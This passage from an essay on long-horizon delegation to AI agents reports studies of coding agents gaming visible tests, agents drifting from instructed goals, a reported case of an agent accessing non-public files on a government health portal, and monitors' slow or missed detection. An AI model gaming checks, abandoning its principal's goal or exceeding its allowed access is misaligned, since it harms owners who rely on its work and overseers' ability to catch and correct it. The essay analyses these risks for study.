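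Postponing the bonus until the end of the ten years is only a limited safeguard. The imitator's fund lasts that long with probability 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, in which case the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young give this as the *expected* bonus, but their formula omits the chance that the fund has already collapsed. With that chance included, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, still a large sum for no skill, and the imitator also collects the annual fees. Foster and Young conclude that the delay does not deter a manager who is patient and doesn't mind risk. A patient AI agent would need less deferred pay to motivate it, but its patience would also make deferral less effective against this kind of gaming.

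Another problem with penalties is that any penalty large enough to keep out imitators who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose investors require a $1 million deposit, which they keep if the fund collapses within five years. A skilled manager who could earn 11.1% a year on that money elsewhere would forgo about $690,000, so the fee must exceed that to attract one. An imitator receives the fee with probability 0.59 and loses the deposit with probability 0.41, so the contract is worth taking if the fee exceeds $1 million × 0.41/0.59, which is also about $690,000.

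Foster and Young's later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the analysis to clawbacks, which let investors take back bonuses they have paid. It finds that neither clawbacks nor postponed bonuses eliminate gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their return histories.

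The forest agent cannot trade options on trees, but it can take similar bets, for example by neglecting firebreaks. Suppose keeping them clear costs $20 per hectare a year, and neglecting them creates a 1% yearly chance of a fire that destroys the stand. When the trees are worth $2,000 per hectare, the $20 saved each year equals the average yearly loss from fire. When they are worth $8,000, the average loss rises to $80. In both cases, the accounts look $20 better in every year without a fire, and there is a 67% chance of no fire in the full 40 years.

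The agent may not think it is gambling. Foster and Young point out that investors suffer equally whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely mistakes a run of luck for skill. An agent that cut the firebreak budget because no fire had ever occurred would look just as successful as one that concealed the risk on purpose.

The theorem applies only to principals who look at nothing but results. An owner could discover the gamble by inspecting the firebreaks, but only if the owner knows that they matter, and the rarer a danger is, the less likely past results are to reveal it.

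### Dressing up results before a renewal

Principals who can end a project early usually look at interim results when deciding whether to continue it. This gives the agent a date by which the results need to look good.

Venture capitalists often fund a new company in stages and keep the option to abandon it between stages. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) presents a model in which this option tempts the entrepreneur to make short-term performance look better than it is, so that the investor is less likely to pull out. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), the entrepreneur always does this if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

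Convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares, can weaken an entrepreneur's incentive to exaggerate results. Good-looking results still make the investor less likely to abandon the company, but they also make the investor more likely to convert the loan and take part of the entrepreneur's profit. The method works because entrepreneurs care about their share of the profits. An owner might use it with the company that supplies the forest agent, but there is no obvious equivalent for the agent itself.

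A principal may have good reasons to want the power to replace an agent, but that power can encourage gaming. *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?* (Bebchuk and Levit, 2019) reduces Stein's model to two periods, with a shareholder vote on replacing the manager in between. First-period profit is the sum of the manager's ability, luck and whatever the manager has secretly taken from the second period. As long as better profits make dismissal less likely, any rule that makes dismissal easier gives the manager more reason to inflate first-period profit. Bebchuk and Levit still see value in letting shareholders remove managers, because shareholders would otherwise be stuck with the bad ones. Even shareholders who intend to stay until the end may accept some inflated results to keep that power.

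The owner of the hillside faces a similar trade-off. Reviewing the agent every five years, with an easy right of dismissal, lets the owner remove a bad one sooner, but it also creates seven occasions before the harvest when appearances matter. If the owner keeps whichever agents look best at each review, those that happen to produce attractive interim results will remain. This is true even if AI agents, unlike managers, don't fear for their jobs or want to stay.

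Private equity offers some practical evidence. Funds buy companies, hold them for years, and estimate their value themselves until they sell them. Managers often ask investors for money for their next fund while the current one still holds many unsold companies. In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (2017), Barber and Yasuda found that a fund's current ranking among funds of the same age strongly affects whether its managers can raise another. Performance tended to peak around the time of fundraising and slip afterwards, particularly for managers without an established reputation. Some of this may be because managers choose to raise money when their results are genuinely strong.

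In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2019), Brown, Gredil and Kaplan looked for inflated valuations more directly and found signs that some poorly performing managers had exaggerated their funds' values while raising money. Those managers were less likely to raise their next fund, which suggests that investors on average saw through the exaggeration. The best-performing funds, if anything, appeared to understate their values.

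This is reassuring about false reports, because an inflated estimate does no damage to the companies in the fund, and an investor who recognises it has lost little. But the owner of a hillside with neglected ditches still suffers the damage after recognising that the accounts are misleading. The owner also has only one hillside to judge by, whereas private-equity investors can compare many funds, including finished ones from the same managers.

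### Coding agents and visible tests

AI researchers usually call gaming "reward hacking", and it is convenient to measure in software. Developers often judge an agent's program by running automated tests, many of which the agent can see and use while it works. Researchers can hold back other tests and run them at the end.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a tool for reading a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check combinations of those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, since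 the specification requires features to work together and a reference program passes every test.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests an agent passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gaps were often large. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

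The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code (the abstract gives 28 without mentioning the percentile). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

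Part of the growth may be due to sparser test coverage of larger programs. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average and those over 25,000 lines had 54, although the larger programs were about nine times as long. That is roughly ten tests per thousand lines for the small programs, compared with one for the large ones. The agents may have been no more inclined to game the tests and no less careful on the larger tasks, but had more room for faults that no visible test would catch.

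Thin coverage doesn't fully explain the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on a compiler task and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to guide it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

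"Reward hacking" is too strong a term for much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues classified few programs as deliberate exploits. Many more had features that worked separately but failed together, including a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers accept that this was not deliberate. An agent that did its best would also show a gap, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. The study had no human programmers for comparison. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the gap mostly reflects limited ability.

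One of the rare exploits shows how selection can lead to gaming. An agent wrote versions of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a separate search program chose which version to keep. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another only imitated a compiler and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the imitation because its visible score was higher. A principal who keeps the agents with the best interim results could make the same mistake.

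*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploits directly instead of inferring them from scores. It consists of 20 tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in total. Time limits ranged from 2 to 10 hours, and no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. With help from a language model, the researchers then read the full record of every run and rated how suspicious it was.

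In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of the 132 earned any reward. The rates ranged from 26.0% of runs for GPT-5.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The software that runs the model may also matter. In a smaller analysis of failed runs, Desai and colleagues classified 57% of GPT-5.5's failures as reward hacking when it ran in an open-source agent program, and 24% when it ran in OpenAI's own.

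The defences' perfect record may overstate how well they worked, because the researchers could count only the exploits that left traces or set off an alarm. An agent that cheated without doing either would have been counted as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues describe their exploit rates as lower bounds. They had also prepared for cheating far more thoroughly than most employers would, for instance by having another agent search every task for loopholes before the study began. Still, the result shows that attempts at gaming can fail when the principal expects them and has built hidden checks.

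Gaming can also distort the measurements people use to track AI progress. In June 2026, METR found that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was longer if it counted runs with cheating as successes than if it counted them as failures. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly.

### Longer tasks and longer waits

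These studies concern longer tasks, but none tests longer payoff delays. SpecBench varies the amount of code, and its runs typically took two to four hours. SWE-Marathon contains only long tasks, so it cannot show whether agents cheat more on long tasks than on short ones. METR's horizons measure how long tasks take humans. In both coding studies, the researchers could run the hidden checks as soon as the agent had finished, whereas the owner of a young forest cannot check the final result that soon.

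SpecBench's closest test of duration compares results across successive rounds of revision. The typical gap never disappeared as agents kept working, and it grew in later rounds with Codex and Claude Code. The worst gaps often grew too. So giving an agent more time to improve its work does not reliably remove gaming, at least while the visible tests are its only guide. But the extra time was only hours, and a hidden test was available after every round.

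A longer payoff delay could make gaming either easier or harder. It gives the principal more occasions to reward or replace agents based on interim results, but it also gives hidden costs more time to appear. The manager with a 10% chance each year of losing everything has a 59% chance of looking good after five years but only a 1.5% chance after 40. In Stein's model, the cost of inflated earnings comes the very next year. Gaming is best suited to a 40-year delay when its costs are very rare, like the fire with a 1% chance each year, or appear only at the end, like defects in timber that looks sound until a buyer cuts into it.

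To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks and visible tests, and vary only when they reveal the hidden results. Until then, they would keep selecting agents by their visible scores and have later work build on the selected agents' programs. SWE-Maintain has part of this design, since its agents build on their own earlier code, but nobody selects among the agents between steps.

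## How an agent's objective can change unnoticed

Premise 3 is about objective drift, a change during the delegation in the goal that an agent's actions serve. The agent starts out serving the owner's goal and passes every test in its first year, but later serves something else. This differs from gaming a measure, which an agent can do while pursuing the same goal throughout.

The definition refers to actions because those are what an owner can observe. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *Technical Report*, an early attempt to measure drift. They describe an agent as having a goal when that helps to predict its behaviour, and make no claims about what goes on inside it.

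### Five explanations for an unthinned stand

Suppose the owner visits the hillside in year 20 and finds that the agent has not thinned the crowded trees. Objective drift could explain this, but so could at least four other things.

The mandate may have been wrong from the start. If it was to maximise the volume of timber when the owner meant its value, the agent is following it correctly, and a careful reader could have caught the mistake before planting. Or the agent may have favoured volume all along and concealed this during the tests before its appointment. It may also still be aiming for value but be incompetent at judging when to thin. Or the owner's wishes may have changed. Perhaps the original plan was a single late thinning, and the owner now needs money and wishes there had been an earlier one.

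These explanations call for different remedies. The owner can rewrite a bad mandate, tell the agent about a change of plan, or replace an agent that is dishonest or incompetent. Better tests at the start would not have revealed drift, because the goal had not yet changed. Replacing a drifted agent may not help either, if the altered goal is already in the notes its successor will read.

Agents also have to adapt, which can look like drift. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in the agent's governing objective that nobody with authority approved. By this definition, an agent fixing a login fault may also update a related security library, but it has drifted if it turns to unrelated database queries. Many cases are less clear. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators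 have no agreed criterion for goal drift and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation is still an open problem.

Asking an agent to repeat its instructions only tests its memory, so an owner can't tell from the answer whether the agent's objective has changed. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) therefore has a category for models that accurately restate a constraint at the end of a conversation in which they broke it.

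### Waiting for the wrong thing

Drift is hardest to notice when the new goal calls for the same actions as the old one. Suppose the forest agent's yearly reports always lead with the volume of standing timber, and the agent gradually comes to treat that volume as its goal instead of harvest value. In most years, it would leave the trees alone under either goal, because they are still growing and gaining value. It would also protect the seedlings from deer, clear the firebreaks and send the owner the same figures. The evidence from those years is equally likely under either goal, so collecting more of it doesn't help the owner tell which one the agent is pursuing.

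Thinning can help the owner tell the two agents apart, since it reduces the volume now to make the remaining trees more valuable. But a faithful agent will sometimes postpone it too, when small logs are selling badly or the ground is too wet for machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faithful agent postpones a thinning 30% of the time and a drifted one 60%, and that the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has drifted. One postponement raises that chance to 18%, a second to 31% and a third to 47%. If thinning falls due only three times in 40 years, the owner will reach the harvest still thinking the agent is probably faithful, even if it postponed all three.

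In year 40, the agent that kept its original objective sells the timber, while the one whose objective has drifted recommends waiting a few more years. This advice may sound reasonable because the trees are still growing, and an owner who has already waited 40 years may be inclined to accept it.

### Where drift might come from

A language model works from the text in its context, which includes its instructions, the messages it has received and a record of what it has done so far. As a run continues, the record grows and the instructions make up a smaller share of the context. A model that tends to continue patterns may then follow its past behaviour instead of its instructions.

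The context also has a maximum size. When it fills up, the software around the model usually replaces the older text with a summary (compaction), which may omit an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which the summary dropped a user's condition on deleting emails, and the agent then deleted ten of them without approval. In the paper's tests on constraints from real coding sessions, at most 28.6% of the constraints survived compaction. OpenAI has also reported that agents can forget instructions in long runs. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deletion from dilution, in which the instruction is still in the context but has less influence as more text surrounds it.

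A subgoal can also replace the goal it was meant to serve. Arike and colleagues call this intrinsification, a term from earlier work. In their examples, an agent might first seek money or power as a means and then keep it as a permanent objective. The forest agent that comes to pursue standing volume is a milder case. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to detect as it happens because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

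Finally, an agent's objective can drift because of records that someone else wrote, or that the agent wrote for another purpose. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how the instruction "do not delete outside auth" (the folder for login code) can turn into "clean up irrelevant files" when an agent stores or retrieves it imprecisely. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stored notes about a user's unrelated preferences could change how a model used its tools. The notes had much the same effect inside the model as explicit instructions.

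### Trading under pressure

Arike and colleagues tested several of these sources in a simulated investment firm where a language model managed the portfolio. Each quarter, the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell shares. Its standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. It also received messages that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. These included client emails complaining about poor returns and news articles about more successful rivals, but no message directly told the agent to change its goal.

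The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now outdated) drifted over 30 quarters when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

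A harder test for intrinsification required the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. Three of the models drifted substantially, and more so after a longer profit phase. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though it fell slightly short in selling the old ones in the hardest conditions. The other models also did worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. In a forest, a failure to act would be harder to notice than a wrong action, since there would be no invoice for a thinning that wasn't done.

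To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was usually much lower, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. They then restored the other messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift grew with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were imitating what looked like their own earlier replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test is also hard to interpret, because an agent that copies random text cannot operate the trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted a new goal.

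When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end which goal they were following, the answers largely matched the drift scores. This suggests an owner might learn something just by asking, although this is less certain with later models.

### Continuing another model's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed the agents to maximise profit and pressured them for 30 quarters to favour the environment. Every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed zero drift, apart from minor fluctuations. This is the best evidence so far against premise 3, at least for drift within a single run.

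The researchers then took a 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more quarters, still with instructions to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed the instructions.

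In another test, the models inherited a record in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on reducing emissions and should then have switched to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others usually invested new money for profit but failed to sell the inherited environmental shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions were explicit and the same models had recovered fully elsewhere. But unclear instructions can produce similar behaviour. When the researchers left out the sentence saying that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5 mini, which had done well before, no longer kept perfectly to the goal.

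In another test, the principal's instructions changed after 15 quarters from seeking profit to keeping emissions low. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. These agents were still following their original instructions, so they had not drifted, but an owner who revised the forest plan in year 15 would have the same trouble.

How much the agents drift depends largely on the setting. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues had the agent manage an emergency-room queue, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. The newer models recovered much better there from GPT-4o mini's record under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The researchers think this may be mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but they also mention the length of the simulations and the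 models' own values. The samples were small, with ten runs per model in most of the trading tests and five in the emergency room.

Whenever somebody upgrades a long-running agent, a stronger model takes over a weaker one's record, as happened on the hillside in year 12. Over 40 years, this would happen many times. Keeping a safe copy of the mandate would protect it from careless summaries, but many models in the trading test followed the record even though their instructions stated the right goal.

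### A standing rule for twelve tasks

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether coding agents keep following a rule across 12 programming tasks, given in random order. In one condition, the rule was to save time in a payment system by relying on an earlier login check and never repeating it, while the code contained comments in favor of more security. The researchers ran each condition ten times per model and used a program to check whether the agent's code broke the rule.

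GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. A language model checking for deliberate violations found the same pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule in this condition, although one of the ten Grok runs broke it at every task. A different rule required the agent to pass on customer records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini almost always broke that rule when there were opposing comments, but never when there were none.

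Much of the drift was therefore towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke few rules that protected these values, even when the comments argued against them. But Grok Code Fast 1 gave up anonymisation when comments said this would help the company's models.

Some owners would welcome an agent that insisted on more security than they had asked for. The agent might even have good reason to think that the owner's wishes had changed. One of the comments in the code was a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy fault, that the legal department expected large fines, and that all user data must be anonymised immediately. A human programmer might well have obeyed it. Part of what Saebo and colleagues count as drift may therefore be a sensible response to what looked like a new instruction. But the agent could not tell whether the notice was genuine, and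 they warn that anyone able to edit the code could use such notices to manipulate it.

The tasks were in random order, so harder later tasks are unlikely to explain the increase in violations. However, agents that had completed more tasks had usually also read more persuasive comments, so the increase could come from the length of the run, the repeated persuasion, or both. Violations also increased in some runs without opposing comments. In those cases the language model found no clear intent, which suggests that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule.

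How much drift an observer finds can depend on which records they check. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent under pressure had permission to contact only certain people. In all 15 runs, it made at least one database search that left out a required condition, so the results included up to 213 people it was not allowed to contact. It contacted someone outside the permitted group in only two runs. An inspector who checked the agent's completed actions but not its searches would therefore have missed the problem in 13 of the 15 runs.

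As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the trading and coding experiments on the newest models. The closest evidence concerns forgotten instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models on long programming and research tasks. In one set of tasks, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, on average, and further summaries dropped more. For two of the three models, summarising sooner made no measurable difference to performance. The agents could recover most of what the summaries left out from their saved files, but not rules that appeared nowhere else. Good task performance therefore did not show that an agent still had the rules.

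### How long an alarm takes

An owner who reviews the agent regularly wants to know soon after its objective changes, without too many false alarms. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

The owner scores each review with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, this time the probability of the result if the agent has drifted divided by its probability if the agent is still faithful. The owner adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Without the reset, 20 good years would build up a large negative total, and new evidence of drift would first have to cancel it out.

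Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of reviews of a faithful agent and in 50% of reviews of a drifted one. Each warning adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the total, and each review without one subtracts ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. The owner can keep false alarms at least 1,000 reviews apart on average by setting the threshold at ln 1,000, or 6.9, which five warnings in a row would be enough to reach.

No method can do much better than this. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a lower limit on the average delay between a change and the alarm, measured for the worst possible timing of the change. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, CUSUM attains this limit when false alarms are rare. The delay is then roughly

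ln(*A*)/*D*

where *A* is the average number of reviews between false alarms and *D* is the information per review, meaning the average score of a review after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula in terms of evidence. The alarm requires ln(*A*) units of it, and each review supplies *D* units on average.

In the example above, warnings go from 10% of reviews to 50%, which makes *D* about 0.5. With *A* at 1,000, the expected delay is then about 14 reviews. If warnings rose only to about 21%, *D* would be about 0.05 and the expected delay about 138 reviews. For an owner who reviews the agent once a year, those delays are about 14 years and 138 years, and the longer one is more than three full rotations of the forest.

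Tolerating more false alarms helps little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of *A*. Accepting one every 40 reviews instead of every 1,000 would shorten the delays only to about 74 and 7 reviews. Monthly reviews would cut the 138-year delay to less than 12 years, but only if each month brought as much new evidence as a year did before, and trees change little in a month. If a missed thinning takes five years to show in the stems, that lag adds to the delay, so 14 years become 19. In years when an agent that pursues standing volume behaves exactly like a faithful one, *D* is zero, so the reviews cannot detect the drift.

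### Monitors in practice

The formula assumes that the owner knows how often each kind of result occurs before and after the change, but real monitors have to estimate this. Itkin applied the theory to language models that start making things up in the middle of an answer, where the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Much of the gap in delay arose because the learned score captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

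*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) deliberately introduced several kinds of failure into AI agents' work and monitored the agents with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over many steps. This is useful because each step of a slow drift can look normal. The monitor detected 66% to 86% of the goal drift in four of the five data sets that contained it. A language model that judged the same kind of run caught all of the goal drift in its test. But deliberately introduced drift starts at a definite step, and a shift that takes years may be much less obvious.

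Monitors may also need a new baseline when the model changes. When Dubey took a monitor set up on one model and applied it to another doing the same work, it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after being recalibrated on healthy runs of the second model. The forest owner would need a new sample of normal behaviour after each upgrade. If the new model had already inherited drift from the old records, the sample would contain that drift, and the monitor would treat it as normal.

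*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that models' performance began to decline at the first turn of a conversation, leaving no stable period to use as a baseline. Even after the researchers removed this early decline and left only the drift they had planned, a CUSUM drift-detection rule developed on one model caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third.

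The reviewer can change too, particularly if it is a language model that someone updates. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways to distinguish such a change from one in the system under review. It also found that the common shortcut of repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new observation raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of cases without drift.

### From hours to years

Runs lasting minutes or hours may show little about what happens over years. The 30 trading quarters represent seven and a half years, but a model gets through them in one continuous text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that public evidence is much stronger for agents completing limited episodes than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 long, real coding sessions and found that even frontier models can depart from their usual manner as assistants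 after such a session, but this finding concerns their manner, not their goals.

The objection is a strong argument against the idea that an agent's goal will keep shifting simply because time passes. Each new run in a 40-year mandate can start with a clean context, which removes any drift the previous context caused. Drift lasts only if something carries it into the next run, such as a summary, a stored note or the record of past decisions. The handover experiments are therefore more relevant to a long mandate than their short duration suggests.

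Whether drift builds up over 40 years depends on how often it enters the records and how often a later run corrects it. Suppose a faithful agent has a 1% chance each year of taking on an altered goal (again an invented figure). If nothing corrects this, the agent has a 33% chance of having drifted by year 40. If a drifted agent also has a 20% chance each year of returning to the owner's goal, the chance that the agent has an altered goal in any given year never rises above about 5%.

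Menon and colleagues' handover test gives some idea of this recovery rate, which was high for GPT-5.1 and low for Qwen3-235B. But the test covered only ten simulated quarters after a single handover, and the two goals called for opposite trades in every quarter. A model that took over the forest in year 12 from an agent pursuing standing volume would find a record of trees left to grow, and a faithful agent would have produced the same record.

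## Why faults found late are costly to correct

After an alarm about the agent, the owner still has to decide what to do, and the remedy takes time to work. The correction lag includes these delays, since it runs from the start of a fault until its effects stop growing. Premise 4 depends on how much damage builds up during that time.

### Detection, decision and repair

Suppose the forest agent saves money by skipping the treatment that keeps a root disease from spreading. The disease starts in one hectare, and the infected area grows by 15% a year (these figures are also invented). If the owner's yearly reviews take 14 years to raise an alarm, as in the earlier example of change detection, the disease will have reached 7.1 hectares. The owner then spends two years getting a second opinion and arguing with the supplier, and the disease spreads to 9.4 hectares. Crews need three more years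 to contain it, and by then it covers 14.2 hectares. Deciding what to do and containing the disease take five of the 19 years, about a quarter of the lag, but the infected area doubles in that time.

Saving a year in any of the three stages would reduce the final area equally, because the area depends only on the total time. But a year of hesitation adds more area when detection has been slow. A year's delay at the start would add 0.15 hectares, while a year's delay after the alarm would add about 1.1.

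Other faults grow more slowly or not at all. If a stand is the wrong species, the owner loses a year of useful growth for every year it stays in the ground. Replanting in year 25 delays the harvest from year 40 to year 65, which cuts its present value by 52% at a 3% discount rate. If the agent once overpaid a nursery, the owner loses little more by finding out late. Some software faults, such as the failed tests in SWE-Maintain, persist because later work inherits them. Premise 4 is therefore true of many faults but not all.

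### Three months to correct a breach

An incident in Australia shows how the stages can add up. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use and had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the later events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

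| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's confirmation of the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI found its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal only because its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July had prompted it to review earlier runs. The government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, which went to an address for public tip-offs and was not noticed for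 almost 36 hours.

Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned it was better to give partial information early. The wait did not produce a complete account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

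The delay may have done little damage in this case. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or kept any access. The agent had not created the weakness in the portal, but for almost three months someone else could have exploited it while the people able to fix it did not know about it.

Looking for old faults is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review covers tests going back to November 2025, so some of the faults it finds could be almost a year old.

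In November, the Australian government said it would set up a regulator and require AI companies to report such incidents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation next year. A duty to report could shorten the 29 days between discovery and notification, but not the 54 days before discovery, because a company cannot report what it has not found.

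### Correcting with old information

Even an owner who knows what is wrong and is free to act may have to act gently if the information is old. Suppose the owner of the forest wants to keep a herd of 100 deer, enough to earn some money from hunting but few enough for the seedlings to survive. The owner judges the size of the herd from damage to the trees and tells the agent to adjust the cull in proportion to the excess. The simplest equation for this kind of delayed control is

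x′(t) = −*K*·x(t − τ)

Here x is the number of deer above the target, and x′ is how fast that number changes. The delay τ is the age of the owner's information. The correction strength *K* is the fraction of the last observed excess that the owner removes per unit of time.

Suppose a herd has 10 deer too many, and its owner reduces it at a yearly rate of twice the excess they see, which is 20 deer a year. If the owner's information is a year old, the herd reaches its target after six months, but the owner still sees 10 deer too many and keeps culling. By the end of the year there are 10 too few, and six months later 15 too few. The owner then overcorrects and ends up with 21 too many. With information only a month old, the same rule would bring the herd to its target without overshooting.

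Whether the swings grow or shrink depends on the product *K*τ. To find the boundary, *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) substitutes the trial solution x = e^(λt), which turns the equation into λ = −*K*e^(−λτ). At the boundary, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so λ is a purely imaginary number, *ib*. This requires cos(*b*τ) = 0 and *b* = *K* sin(*b*τ). The first solution is *b*τ = π/2 with *b* = *K*, so the swings begin to grow once *K*τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57.

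Below that limit, errors die out, and above it the swings grow without bound. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) adds that errors swing back and forth before dying out if *K*τ is between 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) applies the equation to growing roots and finds that each full swing at the limit takes four times the delay, which would be 20 years for an owner whose information is five years old.

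Old information delays the discovery of a fault and also slows its repair, because a principal whose information is twelve times as old must correct twelve times as gently. With information a month old, the principal can remove an error at a rate of up to 157% of its last observed size per month, but with information a year old, the limit is 13% per month. Even the strongest correction that avoids overshooting takes about 4.4 times the age of the information to remove 95% of an error, or 22 years if the information is five years old.

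The equation describes an owner who reacts only to the latest reading. An owner who also kept count of the deer already culled and knew how the herd would respond could correct more firmly. On the other hand, the equation assumes that every correction can be reversed. A herd can recover from too much culling, but an owner can't undo thinning the stand too heavily.

### Why stopping halfway looks wasteful

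Some faults are serious enough that people must consider abandoning the whole strategy. Abandoning a long-term strategy early forfeits almost all of its value, because that value comes at the end.

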